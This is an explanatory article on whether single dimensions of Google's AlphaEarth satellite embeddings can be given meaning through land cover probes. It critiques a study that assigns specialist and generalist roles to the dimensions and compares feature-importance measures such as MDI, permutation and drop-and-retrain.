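# Giving meaning to single dimensions of an embedding model from their importance to particular classes

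## Embeddings, dimensions, classes and the claim to be tested

An embedding is the fixed-length list of numbers that a trained machine-learning model outputs for an input, such as a word, a photograph or a patch of ground. Each position in the list is a dimension. Together the numbers place the input at a point in a space, and training tends to place similar inputs close together. *Earth Embeddings* (Stewart, Fang and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea from Word2Vec, a 2013 method that turned words into such lists, through the language model BERT to CLIP, which puts images and text into one shared space. The appeal is largely economic, because one organisation pays once to train a large model on broad data (a "foundation model") and everyone else works with its compact output.

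The output is hard to interpret, though, because embedding dimensions have only index numbers, whereas a pixel in an ordinary satellite image holds named quantities, such as the reflectance in red light. One way to name the dimensions is to use classes, the categories that a classifier has to recognise. If a dimension helps a classifier recognise only water, it is called the water dimension. If it helps with cropland and grassland, it is named after something those two have in common.

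### A small example

Suppose a model turns every patch of ground into four numbers. Here are three patches from two classes:

| Patch | Class | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 | Dimension 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pond | Water | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reservoir | Water | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Wheat field | Cropland | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The squares in each row add up to 1, so every embedding has length 1. A natural measure of similarity for such embeddings is the dot product, which multiplies two rows position by position and adds up the results. Pond and reservoir score 0.80, pond and field 0.10, and reservoir and field 0.14, so the two water patches are close and the field is far from both. All four dimensions contribute to this result.

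A model is frozen when its parameters no longer change, so the same input always yields the same embedding. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained on frozen embeddings to find out what can be predicted from them. For an input x, the frozen model computes the embedding φ(x), and the probe f turns φ(x) into a probability for each class.

The simplest probe for the table is a single rule, such as calling a patch water if dimension 1 is above 0. This rule gets all three patches right, as do "dimension 4 above 0.3" and "dimension 3 below 0.6". No such rule works for dimension 2, where the reservoir and the field tie. With so few patches, three useful dimensions out of four is close to what we would expect by chance. If the numbers were random, the lone field would have the highest or the lowest value on any given dimension two times in three, and a single threshold would then separate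 it from the water. This is one reason researchers train a probe on one set of inputs and score it on another, the set-up that *Conditional probing* (2021) formalises.

With more than two classes, a common approach is the one-against-rest task, which trains the probe to separate one class from all the others pooled together. If we add a forest patch to the table, the task for water becomes separating water from a mixture of cropland and forest, which doesn't require distinguishing cropland from forest. A dimension that scores well on this task therefore sets water apart from that particular mixture.

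### AlphaEarth as the running case

AlphaEarth Foundations is a model from Google and Google DeepMind that summarises a year of satellite observations. Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues (2025) describe its design and training in *AlphaEarth Foundations*. Google distributes the output as the Satellite Embedding dataset, which has one 64-dimensional embedding per calendar year for each 10-metre pixel of land and shallow water. By July 2026 the series covered 2017 to 2025, according to Stewart and colleagues. *Earth Embeddings as Products* (Fang, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) describes such datasets as "frozen" assets, meaning that a user downloads the numbers and never runs the model.

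Google labels the 64 dimensions A00 to A63 and, following the custom for satellite images, refers to them as bands. Each takes a value between −1 and 1 and has no physical unit. As in the small example, every embedding has length 1:

A00² + A01² + … + A63² = 1

The average squared value is therefore 1/64, and a typical value is about 1/8, or 0.125, in size. The constraint also makes the dimensions depend on one another. If one of them has a value of 0.8, its square is 0.64, so the squares of the other 63 must add up to 0.36.

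Descriptions of what goes into the model often run two things together. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEarth Foundations helps map our planet in unprecedented detail* (2025), the launch announcement, lists optical images, radar, 3D laser mapping and climate simulations as information that the model combines. El Moussaoui, El Hachimi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings*, count laser and climate data among the inputs from which the model computes an embedding. The list of sources in Brown and colleagues is narrower:

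| Use in AlphaEarth | Sources |
|---|---|
| Inputs, and also training targets | Sentinel-1 radar; Sentinel-2 optical images; Landsat 8 and 9 optical and thermal images |
| Training targets only | Climate data; laser measurements of vegetation height; elevation; gravity fields; longer-wavelength radar; a US land cover map; text from Wikipedia and from species records |

During training, the model had to produce embeddings from which it could reconstruct or match the targets. To compute the embedding of a new pixel, it uses only the images in the upper row, without coordinates. So if a dimension follows rainfall, the model has learned to infer something about rainfall from how the ground looks, since it receives no rain gauge or weather model data directly at this stage.

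The US land cover map in the lower row also matters because people later look for land cover classes in the dimensions. The paper evaluates version 2.0 of the model, but the dataset comes from version 2.1, which adds a US crop map to the training targets. At least for the United States, then, the training used some information about human land categories.

Fang and colleagues list the code and weights of AlphaEarth as closed. Outside researchers can study the 64 numbers, but they cannot alter an input image and see which dimensions change.

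### The claim in four steps

The clearest statement of the class-based approach is a study of AlphaEarth and land cover, Benavides-Martínez, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *What on Earth is AlphaEarth?*, which tests each of eleven land cover classes against the other ten. (They number the dimensions A01 to A64, so their labels presumably run one ahead of Google's.) A version has since appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Geoscience and Remote Sensing*, according to the reference list of *Evaluating AlphaEarth Embeddings for Crop Mapping* (2026). Reduced to its skeleton, the reasoning has four steps:

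1. Contribution: a dimension helps a probe to recognise a class.
2. Exclusivity: it does so for that class alone, or for several classes jointly.
3. Role: it therefore has a function in the embedding, as a specialist for one class or as a generalist across several.
4. Name: that function has a description in ordinary words, which comes from the one class or from whatever the several classes share.

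Contribution and exclusivity can be measured, and anyone with the same probe, classes and scoring method can repeat the calculation. Inferring a dimension's role from these measurements is a much larger step, because it uses the behaviour of a probe to draw a conclusion about how the embedding itself is organised. Naming the dimension goes further still, from what it does to what it means. Benavides-Martínez and colleagues describe the names they give to dimensions as task-dependent approximations "rather than fixed semantic labels".

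Benavides-Martínez and colleagues expect such labels to help non-experts trust a model's output, let a mapping team choose the dimensions that suit its task, and reduce computing and storage costs. Google DeepMind puts the dataset at more than 1.4 trillion embeddings a year. At 64 bytes each, these take up about 90 terabytes, so each dimension a user can safely drop saves about 1.4 terabytes per annual layer. Other software can also use the labels. *Physically Interpretable AlphaEarth Foundation Model Embeddings Enable LLM-Based Land Surface Intelligence* (2026) compiles a "dimension dictionary", a lookup table from dimensions to environmental variables, so that a language model can answer questions about a place from its embedding.

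Google advises against interpreting the dimensions individually. In the Earth Engine catalogue, it describes the bands as "not independently interpretable" and tells users to include all 64 in any analysis, because together they give one position in the embedding space. Google's tutorial *Introduction to the Satellite Embedding Dataset* goes a little further by saying that the individual bands have "no independent meaning", which is a claim about the bands themselves and not only about what users can do with them. Neither page reports an experiment testing this. The advice deserves some weight because Google built the model, but it does not settle whether single dimensions have meaning.

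The advice and the four-step claim also conflict less than they seem to. Google can be right that no band is interpretable by itself even if some band helps to recognise water and none of the other classes considered. Young and Keshav (2026), in *Earth embeddings are decomposable records of the land surface*, make the general point that a dimension can be useful to a classifier without having a readable meaning, because the top of its range may pick out one kind of surface and the bottom an unrelated one. The dispute is about giving dimensions roles and names. The catalogue's advice is compatible with the claim that some dimensions contribute to particular classes, but not with then discarding the other dimensions.

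### Readable, relied on, or standing for

Much of the confusion in this area comes from treating three questions as one: whether one can predict the class from a dimension, whether a classifier relies on that dimension, and whether the dimension stands for the class. The answers can differ for the same dimension and class.

Readability is a property of the embeddings and the labels. A class is readable from a dimension if the dimension's values differ enough between the class and the rest for some rule to exploit the difference. In the small example, water is readable from dimensions 1, 3 and 4. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) links probing to the old philosophical notion of carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer about temperature. Smoke carries this information whether or not anybody is looking. A successful probe shows that its input contains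 information of this sort. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, notes that researchers have taken good probe performance as a sign of several things, including the quality of a representation and the ease of extracting a property from it, and warns that what follows is "less obvious".

Reliance depends on the particular probe, so a dimension can be readable even if a given probe does not use it. The rule that tests dimension 1 uses neither dimension 3 nor dimension 4, although either would have worked equally well on the three patches. A different training run or type of classifier might produce a probe that uses dimension 4 and not dimension 1.

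Conversely, a good probe may need a dimension whose sign alone doesn't help predict the class. Suppose a class consists of all inputs for which two dimensions have the same sign, and all four combinations of signs are equally common. Predicting the class from the sign of one dimension is then no better than tossing a coin, so the probe has to rely on both.

Naming a dimension suggests that it stands for something, which is the most demanding of the three relations. Dimension 1 is high for the pond and the reservoir and low for the wheat field. It might follow open water, flatness, darkness in the infrared, or any other quantity that happens to be higher for these two water bodies than for this one field. A probe that only has to separate water from cropland works equally well in each case, so its success doesn't show which quantity the dimension follows.

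Philosophers have tried to specify what more "standing for" requires. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three criteria that Harding proposed in 2023 for models of language. One is that the system itself must use the information in its internal state to perform its task. The four-step claim does not establish this for AlphaEarth, because the classifier that relies on a dimension is not part of AlphaEarth, and someone trained it later for another purpose. The components that did use the 64 numbers in the original system include the small networks that reconstructed the training targets from them, but outsiders have no access to those networks. A land cover probe's reliance on a dimension is therefore evidence about the probe, and only indirectly about the model that produced the embedding.

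Harding also requires that a representation can be wrong. A high value on a dry car park is a mistake if dimension 1 stands for water, but only an exception if the dimension merely tends to be high where there is water. *Representation in large language models* drops this requirement, on the ground that misrepresentation does not by itself explain anything. Harding's version looks more useful for labelling dimensions for mapmakers, because a mapmaker who sees a band labelled "water" will take a high value to mean water and needs to know how often that is wrong.

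## How one study assigned roles to the 64 AlphaEarth dimensions

Benavides-Martínez and colleagues labelled one AlphaEarth dimension "water" and assigned roles to 42 others by running very many small classification experiments and counting how often each dimension turned up. The land cover labels for these experiments came from WorldCover 2020, a global map from the European Space Agency (ESA) that assigns every 10-metre pixel to one of eleven classes. Some of these classes are broader than they sound. Tree cover includes plantations and places where trees cover as little as 10% of the ground, and permanent water includes places that are under water for only nine months of the year.

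### One experiment, repeated 130,000 times

In each experiment, the researchers trained a probe to distinguish one class from all others within one randomly placed region. The probe used one of four tree-based algorithms, which classify a pixel through a series of threshold tests, such as whether dimension 12 is above 0.1. They trained it on 75% of the data and scored it on the other 25%.

The study used the trained probe to rank all 64 dimensions by mean decrease in impurity (MDI), which adds up how much each dimension reduces the mixing of classes at the questions that use it. It then retrained the probe on the top-ranked dimension alone, on the top two, and so on up to the top 30, recording eight measures of performance each time. As the number of dimensions increases, performance for every class climbs steeply at first and then flattens.

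The researchers ran more than 130,000 of these experiments, or about 12,000 per class if divided equally. Averaging over that many runs reduces the effect of which region each one happened to use, but it doesn't remove the effects of anything all the runs share, such as the use of tree-based models or errors in the map that supplies the labels.

Each probe also has to work only inside its own region. A desert region may contain little besides bare ground and some grass, so a probe there has to distinguish bare ground from fewer other types of land cover than a worldwide probe would, and it probably needs fewer dimensions. Neighbouring pixels also tend to look alike, so a test pixel is easy to classify if it lies beside a training pixel. Brown and colleagues limited this effect in their own evaluations of AlphaEarth by keeping points at least 1.28 km apart. A plain 75/25 split within one region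 does not keep training and test pixels apart, so its scores may be too high.

### The 98% cut

To turn the rankings into roles, the researchers averaged the curves for each class and found how many dimensions were needed to reach 98% of the performance with all 64. The class's list contains that many dimensions.

The researchers chose the list's members using a separate calculation. They gave each dimension an association score for each class, equal to the share of that class's experiments in which the dimension ranked among the two most important. They then filled the list with the highest-scoring dimensions to get the class's minimum subset. Because the list's length and members come from different calculations, this procedure alone doesn't guarantee that the chosen set reaches 98%.

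Benavides-Martínez and colleagues prefer this cut to a threshold on the importance values, which they consider arbitrary, because it ties each role to demonstrated classification performance. That is a fair point, since MDI has no natural value above which a dimension starts to matter. But 98% is also a choice, and it isn't equally strict for all classes. Suppose the measure is accuracy. If the full set gets 90% of pixels right, the target is 88.2%, so errors may rise by about a fifth, from 10% to 11.8%. If the full set gets 99% right, the target is about 97%, and errors may almost triple. An easy class can therefore reach its target with a much larger relative increase in errors, which may partly explain why water needs so few dimensions.

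Where the curve is flat, a small change in the cut can make the list much longer. If each extra dimension adds only 0.2% of full performance near the cut, moving the cut from 98% to 99% adds five dimensions. Longer lists overlap more. As long as the rankings stay the same, a higher cut can add classes to a dimension but never remove any, so it can turn a specialist into a generalist but not the reverse. If every list included all 64 dimensions, no specialists would remain. The study acknowledges that other cuts would give different subsets and possibly different roles, and it leaves the size of this effect to later work.

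Once the eleven lists exist, the roles follow from counting how many lists contain each dimension:

| Number of lists | Category in the study | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Specialist | 20 |
| 2 | Low-generalist | 11 |
| 3 | Mid-generalist | 9 |
| 4 or more | High-generalist | 3 |
| 0 | Uninterpreted | 21 |

### The eleven lists

The study publishes its results by dimension. Rearranged by class, they look like this, in the study's own numbering:

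| Class | Size | Exclusive dimensions | Shared dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 2 | A64 | A62 |
| Mangroves | 4 | A05, A27 | A10, A53 |
| Built-up | 5 | A09, A35 | A08, A37, A56 |
| Snow/ice | 5 | none | A03, A15, A45, A56, A61 |
| Tree cover | 6 | A16, A23 | A28, A34, A51, A52 |
| Herbaceous wetland | 7 | A04, A11, A25, A29 | A10, A14, A36 |
| Cropland | 8 | A12, A50 | A03, A07, A14, A51, A60, A61 |
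| Bare/sparse vegetation | 10 | A63 | A10, A13, A36, A37, A45, A52, A55, A59, A61 |
| Grassland | 10 | A41 | A03, A13, A14, A28, A40, A43, A45, A60, A62 |
| Moss/lichen | 12 | A44, A57 | A07, A08, A15, A37, A43, A53, A55, A56, A59, A61 |
| Shrubland | 12 | A18, A21, A26 | A03, A13, A34, A40, A45, A51, A52, A60, A62 |

Snow/ice is missing from the printed table of sizes. Its size of five comes from counting the dimensions the study associates with it. Counting this way gives the printed size for each of the other ten classes, so the figure is fairly reliable.

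At the 98% cut, the study's tables contain 20 exclusive dimensions and 23 shared ones, although its text describes a "predominance of specialist embedding dimensions", with fewer shared ones. Shared dimensions are more dominant in the lists for individual classes, where exclusive dimensions fill only 20 of the 81 places across all eleven lists. Exclusive dimensions make up half or more of the list for just three classes: water, mangroves and herbaceous wetland.

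Snow/ice fits the proposed hierarchy poorly. Benavides-Martínez and colleagues describe the high-generalists as contributing little to any individual classification task, and suggest that they reflect broad gradients in climate or terrain. Yet all three high-generalists are among the five dimensions on the snow/ice list. A dimension is listed for a class if it ranks near the top in many of that class's experiments, so by the study's own measure, these three are not minor contributors, at least for snow/ice.

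How easily a class can be told apart from similar classes seems to explain the number of dimensions it needs better than how varied it looks. The study offers both explanations, but variety fits the results less well than the study suggests. It measured variety as the average variance across the bands of 100 Sentinel-2 images, and linked greater variety to a greater need for dimensions. Water fits this pattern, since it looks uniform and needs only two dimensions. But built-up land looks the most varied of all eleven classes and needs only five, fewer than seven other classes. Grassland, shrubland and bare ground have no sharp boundaries between them, and all three need many dimensions.

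How much storage the short lists save depends on how many classes a user wants to map. The study's estimate of up to 90% less data is about right for a single class with six dimensions out of 64. A map of all eleven classes needs every dimension on any list, which is 43 dimensions, a saving of one third. The reported savings in classification time, between 20% and 80%, are also for one class at a time.

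### A64 and A34 from raw result to role

In the experiments on water, average performance reaches the 98% mark with two dimensions. A64 and A62 rank in the top two most often, so they form water's minimum subset. A62 is also on the lists for grassland and shrubland, which makes it a mid-generalist, and the study names it "riparian mosaics", after landscapes where open vegetation meets rivers. A64 is on no other list, so it is the specialist for permanent water. The study justifies this role by the fact that water absorbs nearly all near-infrared and shortwave-infrared light and has a smooth texture. These are properties of water, and the study did not check whether A64 follows infrared reflectance.

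The role of A64 depends as much on the lists for the other ten classes as on the list for water. If A64 were the thirteenth most important dimension for shrubland, it would still be a water specialist, because the shrubland list has only twelve places. If that list were one place longer, A64 would be a low-generalist named for both water and shrubs, even though nothing about the embedding or water had changed.

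A34 appears only on the shrubland list of twelve dimensions and the tree cover list of six. Being on two lists makes it a low-generalist, and the study labels it "woody perennial" because shrubs and trees share lasting woody growth and a similar canopy texture. The shrubland and tree cover lists also share A51 and A52, but A51 is on the cropland list too and A52 is on the bare ground list, so these two dimensions get broader names.

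The count behind A34's role doesn't record how highly the dimension ranks for each class, so A34 would be the same kind of generalist whether it came first for trees and twelfth for shrubs or the reverse. The count also doesn't record whether A34 takes similar or opposite values for the two classes, although a name based on what trees and shrubs have in common assumes that the values are similar.

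### What the authors claim and what they leave open

Benavides-Martínez and colleagues conclude that the embedding space has a hierarchical functional organisation, and they propose using shared dimensions as early-warning signs of land degradation or deforestation. They are more cautious about individual dimensions. They call the names task-dependent, say they are not trying to validate a hypothesis conclusively, and leave checking the roles against physical variables to future work. They also warn that the importance scores depend on the algorithm and the data, and that the roles may shift when someone repeats the analysis in a single region.

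The experiments support the modest version much better, because they show that some dimensions repeatedly rank highly for particular classes across many regions. The four categories only sort dimensions by the number of lists they are on, and don't place some dimensions above others as "hierarchical" suggests. The early-warning proposal would need a test on places where land changed between two years, which the study doesn't include.

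The study left 21 dimensions without a role, but this is poor evidence that they are irrelevant to land cover. A dimension can end up without a role because it comes just below the cut for several classes, or because a similar dimension regularly outranks it. It is also possible, as the study suggests, that the 21 dimensions hold information outside land cover, such as atmospheric conditions or properties of the built environment.

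A much less formal exercise shows how far a dimension's role depends on the classes available. *Exploring AlphaEarth Embeddings* (2025), a blog post from the geospatial software company Element 84, presents maps of each dimension over Philadelphia, interpreted by eye. The 27th dimension stood out at the airport, as it did in Boston and Lisbon. Benavides-Martínez and colleagues number this dimension A27 and assign it to mangroves alone. Both observations can be correct, because WorldCover has no airport class and none of the three cities has mangroves. Three cities are thin evidence for an "airport dimension", but they show that "exclusive to mangroves" means exclusive among WorldCover's eleven classes.

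Benavides-Martínez and colleagues recommend A09 and A35 for monitoring cities, but the mismatch in numbering could lead users to select the wrong bands. If the study's labels do run one ahead of Google's, Google's A09 is the study's A10, which the researchers link to bare ground, wetlands and mangroves. The correct choice in Google's dataset would be A08. The two urban specialists are also only part of the built-up list, which includes three shared dimensions.

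Outsiders can check some of this work. The notebook for running the experiments is public, and the derived data is available on request. Guthrie and Benavides (2025) also built an interactive dashboard, with pages for comparing dimensions across classes and for viewing results by location. Its public record from November 2025 links to the code and lists the dashboard as a work in progress. Anyone with the full association scores could recalculate the categories at other cutoffs without running new experiments.

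### How independent the labels are

Benavides-Martínez and colleagues treat the WorldCover labels as independent of AlphaEarth's training data. This is correct in the narrow sense that Brown and colleagues do not list WorldCover among the training sources. If AlphaEarth had been trained to reproduce WorldCover, it would not be surprising to find the WorldCover classes in its dimensions.

However, the labels and the embeddings rest on much of the same evidence. According to CEOS, the international committee that coordinates Earth observation satellites, WorldCover's labels come from gradient-boosted decision trees that were trained on hand-labelled examples and took Sentinel-1 radar, Sentinel-2 optical images and the Copernicus elevation model as inputs. AlphaEarth's training also used all three sources, and the study's probes are tree-based too. If WorldCover mistakes a shaded slope for water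 because both look dark, the embedding probably reflects the same darkness, and a probe that repeats the mistake is counted as correct.

ESA puts the overall accuracy of its WorldCover map at 74.4%, based on independent validation by Wageningen University and the research institute IIASA. CEOS reports that the validation used more than 21,000 sampling units around the world, each with a hundred reference pixels. About a quarter of the map is therefore wrong, though the error rate is probably much lower for water than for shrubland. The study's cutoff depends on the last 2% of performance, measured as agreement with this map, so a dimension near the cutoff could be included because it helps predict the map's errors.

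The experiment could be repeated with better labels, at least for parts of the world. In their evaluations, Brown and colleagues used plots in the United States labelled by human interpreters and a European land survey based on ground visits, and they released the processed data under an open licence. If A64 remained the leading dimension for water on such data, shared map errors would be a much less likely explanation for its role. The same test would be more informative for classes such as shrubland, whose boundaries are hard to draw from images.

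AlphaEarth also learned from land categories directly, because its training targets included a US land cover map, the National Land Cover Database. Brown and colleagues included it to test whether existing maps could serve as "weak supervision". Most WorldCover classes have a close counterpart among the map's 16 classes, which include open water, developed land, shrubland and cultivated crops. During training, a small network predicted the map class from the embedding, and its errors counted half as much as errors in reconstructing a Sentinel-2 image. For the model version that produced the public dataset, Google halved this weight again and gave the same reduced weight to the US crop map.

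This bears on the authors' remark that the functional organisation emerges without any explicit structural constraint known to them. For the United States, the training rewarded embeddings from which a network could predict land cover, so it is unsurprising that a probe can predict it too. But the training did not require one class per dimension, because the network could combine all 64 numbers. The land cover map may therefore help explain why the classes can be predicted from the whole embedding, but it explains much less about why any class would correspond to a single dimension.

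The map's influence may also be small. Brown and colleagues trained versions of the model with more and more types of data, starting with optical images and adding the land cover map and Wikipedia text last. Each addition improved classification on the tasks they selected, but with diminishing returns, which suggests that most of the information about land cover comes from the other sources. They measured the accuracy of whole embeddings, so the result doesn't show how individual dimensions changed. A more direct test would compare the association scores for regions inside and outside the United States, since neither training map covers the rest of the world. The published roles can't be used for this because they pool all regions.

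## Measuring how much a dimension contributes to a class

Researchers score a dimension's contribution to a class in several ways, which can rank the same dimensions differently. Benavides-Martínez and colleagues used MDI. Other common methods are to shuffle a dimension's values and measure how much worse the probe performs, to train a new probe without the dimension, and to read the weights of a linear probe. Researchers can also compare a class with everything else along one dimension without training a probe.

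### Mean decrease in impurity

MDI starts from Gini impurity, which measures how mixed a group is. If a share p of the group belongs to the class and the rest does not, then

G = 2p(1 − p)

A group's impurity is the chance that two random draws from it, with replacement, give one member of the class and one non-member. An evenly mixed group has an impurity of 0.50. A group that is 90% or 10% water has an impurity of 0.18. If a tree splits an evenly mixed group into halves, one 90% water and the other 10%, the split lowers impurity by 0.32.

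In the general form that *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) gives, a dimension's MDI is

MDI(j) = average over trees of Σ p(t) · Δi(t)

where the sum runs over the splits t that use dimension j, p(t) is the share of the training data that reaches the split, and Δi(t) is the decrease in impurity there. The split above adds 0.32 if it comes at the top of the tree, but only 0.032 if a tenth of the data reaches it. MDI has no sign, because the decrease is the same whether the water patches lie above the threshold or below it.

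Training a forest produces the MDI scores as a by-product, which explains much of their popularity. However, in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, Scornet (2020) wrote, "We do not even know what this indicator estimates". The paper then proves that if the inputs are independent and their effects add up, each input's MDI approaches the part of the outcome's variance that the input explains. The proof concerns trees that predict a number, and Scornet warns that extending it to classification is not straightforward. It also requires trees that stop growing early, since fully grown trees inflate the scores.

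MDI is erratic when dimensions predict a class only in combination. One example is the class from earlier, which contains all inputs for which two dimensions have the same sign. If a tree splits on dimension 1 first, both halves are still evenly mixed, so dimension 1 gets a score of 0. Splitting each half on dimension 2 then sorts the inputs perfectly, so dimension 2 gets the full 0.50. A tree that starts with dimension 2 reverses the scores, although the class depends equally on both dimensions. Averaging over many different trees balances the scores, which is why Scornet advises against using a single tree.

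Gini-based importance is also biased towards inputs with more possible cut points, though this matters less for embeddings. *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) simulated five inputs unrelated to the outcome. Gini-based importance still gave higher scores to the continuous input and the inputs with many categories, because more cut points give an input more chances to produce a good split by luck. In a second simulation, only an input with two categories was informative, and Gini-based importance failed to identify it. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) offers a fast correction. The bias should be small for the 64 AlphaEarth dimensions, which are all numbers on the same scale and so should have similar numbers of cut points.

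### Shuffling, retraining, weights and gradients

Permutation importance treats the trained probe as a finished product. It shuffles the values of one dimension among the inputs, which breaks the link between that dimension and the class, and then measures the damage:

Permutation importance(j) = error with dimension j shuffled − error with the original data

The probe itself stays the same, so the score describes how much this particular probe relies on the dimension. Drop-and-retrain importance removes the dimension and lets a new probe make the best of what remains:

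Drop importance(j) = error of a new probe trained without j − error of the full probe

The two scores can differ greatly because a probe may rely heavily on a dimension even when a new probe trained without it could perform about as well. Neither score has a sign to show whether high or low values of the dimension indicate the class.

A linear probe does give a sign. It computes a score for the class as a weighted sum,

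score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₄x₆₄

and a positive weight means that higher values of the dimension raise the score if the others stay fixed. The size of a weight is comparable between dimensions only after adjusting for how much each one varies, because a large weight on a nearly constant dimension changes very little.

Gradient importance extends this idea to neural networks. The gradient ∂f/∂xⱼ is the rate at which the probe's output changes as dimension j increases slightly from its value in a particular input. Its sign can vary from input to input, and researchers often average the absolute values, which removes the sign. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) points out that gradients can also miss sharp boundaries. If a model switches its prediction at a threshold far from all observed inputs, the gradients at those inputs will be low even though the predictions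 on either side differ widely. The measure is nearly useless for tree-based probes because a tree's output is constant between thresholds.

In the simplest case, the choice of measure hardly affects the ranking. Hooker and Mentch show that permutation importance in a linear regression is proportional to the squared weight times the variance of the input. Scornet's result for MDI gives the same quantity, up to a constant factor, when the inputs are independent. The rankings differ when inputs share information or interact.

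### Comparing distributions along one dimension

Scoring every dimension against every class predates satellite embeddings. Şenel, Utlu and colleagues did this for word embeddings in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017). They used 300-dimensional GloVe embeddings of 50,000 English words, which are learned from how often words occur together. They grouped more than 6,500 words into 110 categories, such as jobs, metals and cooking. For each dimension, they then measured how much the distribution of each category's words differed from that of all other words.

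Earlier work had used the category's average value on a dimension, which Şenel and colleagues show can mislead. Words for jobs have similar averages on dimensions 221 (0.38) and 57 (0.44), but they stand out only on dimension 57, because the whole vocabulary averages 0.37 on dimension 221 and −0.05 on dimension 57. Comparing averages can also miss a difference in spread. On dimension 133, words about cars average −0.08 and the vocabulary −0.04, but the car words vary much less, with a standard deviation of 0.15 against 0.35.

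Their score, the Bhattacharyya distance for bell-shaped distributions, takes both differences into account:

D = ¼ ln[¼(σₚ²/σ_q² + σ_q²/σₚ² + 2)] + ¼(μₚ − μ_q)²/(σₚ² + σ_q²)

Here μₚ and σₚ are the mean and standard deviation of the category's words, and μ_q and σ_q are those of the other words. The first term grows as the standard deviations diverge, and the second grows as the means diverge. For cars on dimension 133, the first term is about 0.161 and the second about 0.003, so nearly all of the distance comes from the difference in standard deviation.

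The distance has no sign, so Şenel and colleagues add one afterwards, according to whether the average is higher inside or outside the class. Cars get a minus sign on dimension 133, which is misleading because car words cluster near the middle of the range, and very low values are no more typical of them than very high ones. A decision tree can pick out such a class with two thresholds, but a linear probe can't do so with a single weight.

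Some dimensions resemble the specialists and generalists of the land cover study. Dimension 2 responded mainly to the sciences, dimension 45 to housing, rooms and sciences, and dimension 6 weakly to many categories. But overall, the GloVe dimensions were hard to interpret. Şenel and colleagues also checked how many of a category's words were among a dimension's highest or lowest values, and GloVe scored close to random numbers. An embedding can therefore have a few selective dimensions even if its dimensions mostly don't match human categories.

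| Measure | What it measures | Does it keep the sign? |
|---|---|---|
| MDI | How much the splits on a dimension sorted the training data | No |
| Permutation importance | How much a trained probe relies on the dimension | No |
| Drop-and-retrain | What a new probe loses without the dimension | No |
| Linear weight | How the class score changes with the dimension, others fixed | Yes |
| Gradient | The same, near one particular input | Yes, unless averaged as absolute values |
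| Class distance | How differently the class is distributed on that dimension alone | No, but the averages can supply one |

### Two near-identical dimensions and a weak third

These measures can give very different results. Suppose there are 2,000 patches, half of them water. Dimension 1 is high for 900 of the water patches and 100 of the others, so a single threshold on it classifies 90% correctly. Dimension 2 is almost a copy of dimension 1 and works equally well on the same patches. Dimension 3 is unrelated to both within each class, and a threshold on it classifies only 55% correctly.

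Each tree in the forest splits first on dimension 1 or dimension 2, depending on tiny differences in its training sample. The dimension used for that split scores 0.32. Its near-copy then adds nothing, and dimension 3 adds less than 0.001 in later splits. If half the trees start with each copy, dimensions 1 and 2 each average 0.16. Without the copy, dimension 1 would have scored 0.32, so its score has halved although its relation to water hasn't changed.

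| Test | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDI, averaged over the forest | 0.16 | 0.16 | below 0.001 |
| Accuracy lost by shuffling, for one tree that starts with dimension 1 | 40 points | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy lost by dropping the dimension and retraining | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dropping dimensions 1 and 2 together lowers accuracy from 90% to 55%, erasing nearly all of the probe's gain over guessing, even though the last row suggests that none of the three dimensions matters. Dropping one at a time can't reveal their importance, because the probe can still use the other copy.

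A low score can therefore mean that a dimension carries little information about the class, or that another dimension carries the same information. Only the first would justify calling the dimension unimportant. A list cut at 98% of full performance would include only one of the two copies here and assign no role to the other, even though they are interchangeable. Showing that a set of dimensions is irrelevant requires removing the whole set and retraining. Hooker and Mentch recommend doing this at least for pairs. With 64 dimensions there are 2,016 pairs, so the check requires training about thirty times as many new probes per class as dropping single dimensions, and it would still miss a set of three near-copies.

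Linear weights are also unreliable when two dimensions are nearly identical. If dimensions 1 and 2 were equal, weights of 1 and 0 would give the same predictions as 0.5 and 0.5, or as 3 and −2. In the last case, dimension 2 has a negative weight even though high values of it indicate water. The sign of a weight describes the effect of changing one dimension while the others stay fixed, but nearly identical dimensions rarely change separately.

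### How overlap distorts the scores, and what the remedies measure

Researchers have found the same effects in less artificial settings. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) reports that an input's MDI falls as more copies of it are added to the data, while the score of another input can rise. Overlap can therefore make importance "either misleadingly low or deceptively high". Scornet showed that when two correlated inputs have equal effects, their total importance is fixed, but individual trees can divide it unevenly. At a correlation of about 0.94, his formulas imply that one tree can give an input 98% of the total while another, equally valid tree gives it 2%.

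Overlap can also raise scores. In Scornet's model, an independent input needs more than twice the effect of either correlated input before a tree splits on it first, because a split on one correlated input also captures part of the other's effect. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) identifies this preference as one of two mechanisms that favour correlated inputs, the other being in the shuffling step of permutation importance.

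Shuffling one of two correlated inputs creates combinations that never occur in reality. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a dataset with sex and pregnancy status, in which shuffling produces pregnant men. The probe has to extrapolate to such cases, and its errors on them count as importance. They tested this on simulated data with ten inputs whose true weights they knew. When two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, random forests and neural networks ranked both above three other inputs with the same weight, and often above one whose weight was 20% larger. A linear model, which extrapolates correctly in this case, kept the right order. A later version of the paper, with Zhou as a third author, appeared in 2021 as *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*.

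Shuffling a single dimension almost always creates an embedding that AlphaEarth could never produce, because its length is no longer 1. For example, if a pixel's value of 0.8 on one dimension is replaced by another pixel's 0.1, the squares of its values add up to 0.37 instead of 1. A tree that checks a few thresholds may not be affected by the change in length.

The same constraint affects drop-and-retrain. If a user deletes any one dimension, such as A00, the other 63 values still determine its size, so only its sign is lost, apart from rounding. But practical probes are unlikely to recover the size from those 63 values.

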